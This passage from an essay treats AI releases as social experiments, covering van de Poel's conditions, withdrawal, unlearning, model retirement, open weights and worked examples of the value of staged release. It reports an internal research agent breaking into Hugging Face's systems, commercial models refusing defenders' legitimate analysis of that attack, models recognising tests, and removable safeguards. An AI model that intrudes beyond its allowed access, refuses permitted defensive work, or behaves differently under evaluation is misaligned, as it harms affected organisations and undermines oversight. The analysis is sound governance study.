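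Since the experiment will happen anyway, van de Poel wants society to run it deliberately and in small steps. He takes this idea partly from the philosopher Karl Popper, who preferred piecemeal reform to revolution. He adapted three codes for research on people (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American "Common Rule") into sixteen conditions for deciding when such an experiment is acceptable.

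| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way remains to learn about the risks and benefits. 2. Somebody monitors the risks while protecting privacy. 3. Those in charge can and will change or stop the experiment. 4. They contain the risks as far as is reasonable. 5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more. 6. They keep the set-up flexible and avoid locking society in. 7. They don't undermine society's resilience. |
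| Doing good | 8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits. 9. Everyone knows who is responsible for running, monitoring, changing and stopping the experiment. |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. The people affected have information about it. 11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it. 12. The people affected can influence how it starts, runs and ends. 13. They can withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people stay out of it, get extra protection or particularly benefit. 15. The dangers and benefits fall fairly. 16. Any harm is reversible or, failing that, earns compensation. |

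The research codes also require the benefits to outweigh the risks. Van de Poel dropped that requirement because nobody can weigh the two for a technology whose effects are unknown. He also warns against treating his conditions as a checklist. Each is a duty that stronger moral reasons can override, so a release that fails one isn't automatically wrong, but somebody has to supply those reasons.

In this scheme, approval by a democratic body replaces individual consent. A majority could use that power to sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit, so van de Poel adds influence, withdrawal and the conditions of justice. The scheme therefore depends on those protections working for people like Ben, who may have voted no.

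### How current releases measure up

AI companies partly meet the information condition. They publish test results and warn users about mistakes, but they don't tell bystanders anything. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, points out that people may not know they are part of a test when it takes place in ordinary surroundings, and Ben didn't know he was part of one.

The United States does not meet the condition of democratic approval, because neither SB 53 nor the White House accord requires developers to wait for permission.

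Customers have some influence. OpenAI (2026) says it withdrew GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app around the release of GPT-5, then brought it back because some paying users wanted more time and preferred its warmer style. Those users influenced the product's personality, but they would find it much harder to influence how much risk the company takes with its next model. Organisations that build on someone else's model are also in a weak position. Mollen notes that they can decide whether and how to use it, but can't change the underlying model when they find a problem.

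*New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), an essay on van de Poel's conditions, argues that Apple could launch the iPhone without the years of trials a new cancer drug would need because society has let the market decide which digital products are legitimate, and that this is unlikely to change for the latest app. Frontier AI developers now run long safety tests, and OpenAI halted a rollout in September 2026. But unlike drug companies, AI developers can decide for themselves when they have tested enough.

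### When a user stops

"You can always stop" can mean several things, though it sounds like the right to withdraw from a medical study. In the simplest sense, it means Ana can cancel her subscription.

In research ethics, people must be able to leave a study without penalty. Mollen examines this right in "live-in laboratories", homes where researchers test new technology on the residents. Residents who have no other main home can leave the study only by moving house. Mollen argues that having to move amounts to a penalty and also limits their freedom to leave, so researchers shouldn't make a live-in laboratory anyone's main home.

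Cancelling an AI agent is far easier than moving house, but it gets harder with time. Ana would lose very little by cancelling after a month. After two years, the agent might hold her passwords and half-finished correspondence, and she might have forgotten how her bills get paid. The maker could make leaving easier by letting her take her records to another service in a usable form. Otherwise, by the time she has a reason to withdraw, she may find it hard to do so in practice.

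Workers may be unable to leave a system their employer chose, and Ben can't leave because he never joined. He would have to persuade everyone on the street to cancel, and he doesn't know which of them have an agent.

### When a user's data comes out

A biobank donor who has given broad consent can usually ask the biobank to destroy any blood it still has. A company can delete Ana's stored conversations, but if it has already trained a model on them, their influence is spread across billions of numbers inside the model.

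Researchers in "machine unlearning" look for ways to remove that influence without repeating the whole training run. A developer could split its training data into 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. Removing one person's data would then mean retraining one model instead of all 20. But a large language model gets much of its ability from training on all its data together, so this design could make it considerably worse. Other methods adjust a finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. They take much less computation, but researchers have repeatedly recovered the supposedly removed material, sometimes with only a little extra training.

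The company Ana deals with may not hold the data. Pistilli and Trevelin of Hugging Face point out that companies often deploy models without access to the original training data, which makes it hard to check whose data was used or to ask those people for consent again.

Unlearning also does little about a model's abilities. An agent that had completely forgotten Ana could still work out when Ben's house was empty.

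### When a developer retires or changes a model

Developers often withdraw hosted models. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which would be half a million people on a service with 500 million daily users.

GPT-5.6 will have been available for an even shorter time. iClarified's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna for General Availability* (2026) dates its general release to 9 July 2026. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove it from ChatGPT on 23 December, 167 days later, and make GPT-6.2 Sol the new default. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that some users complained the replacement was worse.

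Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, found that companies almost never delete a retired model completely, and that at least one keeps its old models in storage. Some retired models also stay in use. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that the models removed from ChatGPT, including GPT-5.1 in March, would remain available to developers through the company's programming interface.

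These cases show that a company can withdraw a hosted model from a huge number of people on a date of its choosing. It could presumably act much faster if it found a serious danger. But OpenAI retired these models to concentrate on newer ones, not because they were harmful. A patient who withdraws from a drug trial usually goes back to a treatment with a longer record, whereas a GPT-5.6 user who has spent five months learning its faults has to move to a model that hardly anyone has used for long.

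The right to keep an old model may therefore matter as much for consent as the right to stop using it. The maker of Ana's agent could have left her on January's version until she agreed to June's. Running many versions at once costs money, and an old one may have security holes, so the maker couldn't do this forever. But even a few months would let cautious customers see what happened to everyone else first. A company that has stored the old version can also put people back on it if the new one turns out to be dangerous.

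None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. Commey (2026) emphasises in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that nobody can recall the copies and that skilled users can remove the built-in safeguards. The maker of a downloadable agent could publish a corrected version, but people who preferred the old one could keep using it.

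Developers can still publish weights in stages. OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing the model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, offered Kimi K3 online for 11 days in July 2026 before releasing its weights. The weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came out on the day each model was announced. A delay gives the developer time to learn more and reconsider the next step, but the developer can't take back weights it has already released. A model's size offers a little protection, because large models need more hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, which is more than most individuals can get, though a well-funded criminal group or a government could.

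### When a society changes its mind

Collingridge wanted public debate about a technology to continue after it was in wide use, and accepted that this might sometimes mean reversing deep commitments. Lead shows how long a reversal can take. Genus and Stirling mention that a mistaken limit for safe exposure came from the findings of the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. Leaded petrol had gone on sale in the 1920s. The last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021, and stopping could not remove the lead that people had already breathed in.

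A country that turned against AI agents could ban companies from offering them, and most people would probably stop using them. But it would have trouble finding copies on private computers and could not remove copies abroad. It might also have to retrain people for work that agents had been doing. Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not explaining who counts as affected by a technology or how those people could gain real influence. Without an answer, the companies and customers who depend most on a technology are likely to have the most influence over whether to give it up.

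### What the power to stop is worth

Suppose people will use an AI system for two periods of a year each. If it is benign, it does 10 points of good in each period. If it is harmful, it does 100 points of harm in each. The chance that it is harmful is 8%, and nobody can tell beforehand. If the developer can't take it back, releasing it is worth

0.92 × 20 − 0.08 × 200 = 18.4 − 16 = 2.4.

Now suppose that the developer can stop after the first period, and that if the system is harmful, the developer detects this with probability *d*. The second 100 points of harm then occur only if detection fails, so the release is worth

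0.92 × 20 − 0.08 × [100 + 100(1 − *d*)] = 2.4 + 8*d*.

A 50% chance of detection raises the value to 6.4, and certain detection raises it to 10.4. The latter is more than four times the value of the irrevocable release, even though nobody knows any more about the system beforehand.

Yet the power to stop doesn't make up for knowing nothing about the odds. If the chance of harm is *p* instead of 8%, release is better than doing nothing when

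20(1 − *p*) > (200 − 100*d*)*p*, or equivalently *p* < 20/(220 − 100*d*).

| Chance of detecting harm after the first period | Value of release if the chance of harm is 8% | Highest chance of harm at which release is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 | 9.1% |
| 50% | 6.4 | 11.8% |
| 100% | 10.4 | 16.7% |

Even with perfect detection, someone needs good grounds for thinking that the chance of serious harm is below about one in six.

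False alarms also matter, because stopping a benign system deprives people of its second year of benefits. If the developer stops a benign system with probability *f*, the release is worth 2.4 + 8*d* − 9.2*f*. An alarm that went off half the time whether or not there was any harm would reduce the value to 1.8, compared with 2.4 with no alarm.

Starting with few users limits early losses but makes rare harms harder to find. Suppose an agent does something terrible in one session out of 100,000. A trial of 10,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of including such a case. A trial of a million sessions would almost certainly include at least one, but would include about ten on average.

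### Where it fails

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms should adopt AI, notes that the chance to decide again later has value only if the right to decide is credible, the possible loss is limited, and there is still something meaningful to decide. AI releases can fail to meet all three conditions.

A developer can't stop harm that it hasn't noticed. Monitoring is best at finding what people have thought to look for, so *d* is probably lowest for the unforeseen dangers that make staged release attractive. Anthropic didn't discover a break-in from January until August 2026, even though it had the transcripts. The harm on Ben's street would be harder to spot, because Ben would see only a higher premium. If Ana had run the agent on her own computer, its maker might have had no records to search.

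The right to stop a system is worth less once people depend on it. Suppose that stopping a harmful system does *K* points of damage because hospitals or payrolls have come to rely on it. The release is then worth 2.4 + 0.08*d*(100 − *K*). If *K* is 60, a release with perfect detection is worth 5.6, compared with 10.4 if stopping did no damage. If *K* is above 100, stopping does more damage than carrying on, so the right to stop is worth nothing. Collingridge's dilemma is that *d* and *K* tend to rise together, because the longer people use a system, the better they understand its harms and the more they depend on it.

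Stopping also achieves less if competitors carry on. If rivals' systems would cause 75% of the second period's harm anyway, perfect detection adds 2 points to the value of release instead of 8. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A company that withdrew its model after a year might therefore find that people could download something similar.

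A company that expects this has less reason to stop. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that competitive pressure might lead developers to release systems despite discovering safety risks. It compares them to tobacco companies, which kept selling cigarettes for decades after their own research had linked smoking to cancer. The comparison is harsh on companies that publish their failures, but van de Poel's third condition requires willingness to stop as well as ability. A company's promise to stop would be more credible if a regulator could order a halt.

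Staged release fails worst when the harm is complete before anyone can react. If a harmful system does all 200 points of damage in the first period, the release is worth 2.4 whatever the value of *d*, because there is no harm left to prevent. The extreme case would be a system that killed everyone. A system that helped somebody release a dangerous virus would be similar, since switching it off wouldn't stop the virus spreading.

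An AI system can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its systems. According to Commey, OpenAI investigated and attributed the break-in mainly to a research model that it was using only internally. Hugging Face couldn't have withdrawn from an experiment that it didn't know was taking place, and conditions on release wouldn't have protected it.

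### What waiting costs

The usual objection to this caution is that delay also leads to deaths. If AI would eventually prevent 1% of the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites, a six-month delay would mean about 310,000 more deaths. Those deaths are permanent, so delaying a release can be as irreversible as making one.

But staged release costs less than a complete halt, because some people benefit from the start. In the two-period example, the developer could instead spend the first year testing the system in the laboratory and release it in the second year unless the tests found harm. If the tests would detect harm with probability *w*, this is worth

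0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100(1 − *w*) = 1.2 + 8*w*.

A revocable release is worth 2.4 + 8*d*, so waiting is better only if laboratory tests are at least 15 percentage points more likely to reveal the harm than a year of real use. That is a large advantage to expect from tests that models often recognise. If the chance of harm rises to 15%, real use would have to be about 43 points more likely to reveal it before immediate release became the better choice. The case for releasing early and monitoring is therefore good for a system with firm limits, like Ana's agent, but poor for one whose developers think it might be catastrophic.

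Commey argues that withholding a model may hold back defenders more than well-equipped attackers. A state agency or a rich criminal group can steal a model or obtain a substitute, while a small hospital trying to protect its computers may have to wait. In Commey's illustrative figures, well-equipped attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute and ordinary defenders take about 1.43, so restriction gives the attackers a lead of four or five months.

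The Hugging Face break-in provides some support for this. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, a model they could run themselves. Commey does not conclude that developers should publish everything. Publication would help amateur attackers most, since they have few other ways to get a powerful model, and nobody could undo it. Each of the four release policies in Commey's model performs best under some assumptions. Under the main set, the best is a staged policy that gives selected defenders access before public release.

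For patients who can't wait, the Declaration of Helsinki allows doctors to try an unproven treatment when no effective one exists. Van de Poel didn't apply this rule to technology, but a developer could do something similar by letting medical researchers use a powerful model under supervision before anyone else. Patients would get some of the benefit early, without a general release that exposed everyone to the model. The developer would have to protect the model from theft, and somebody would have to choose which researchers got access. If the developer made that choice alone, it could favour those who paid most, and patients and the public would have little say.
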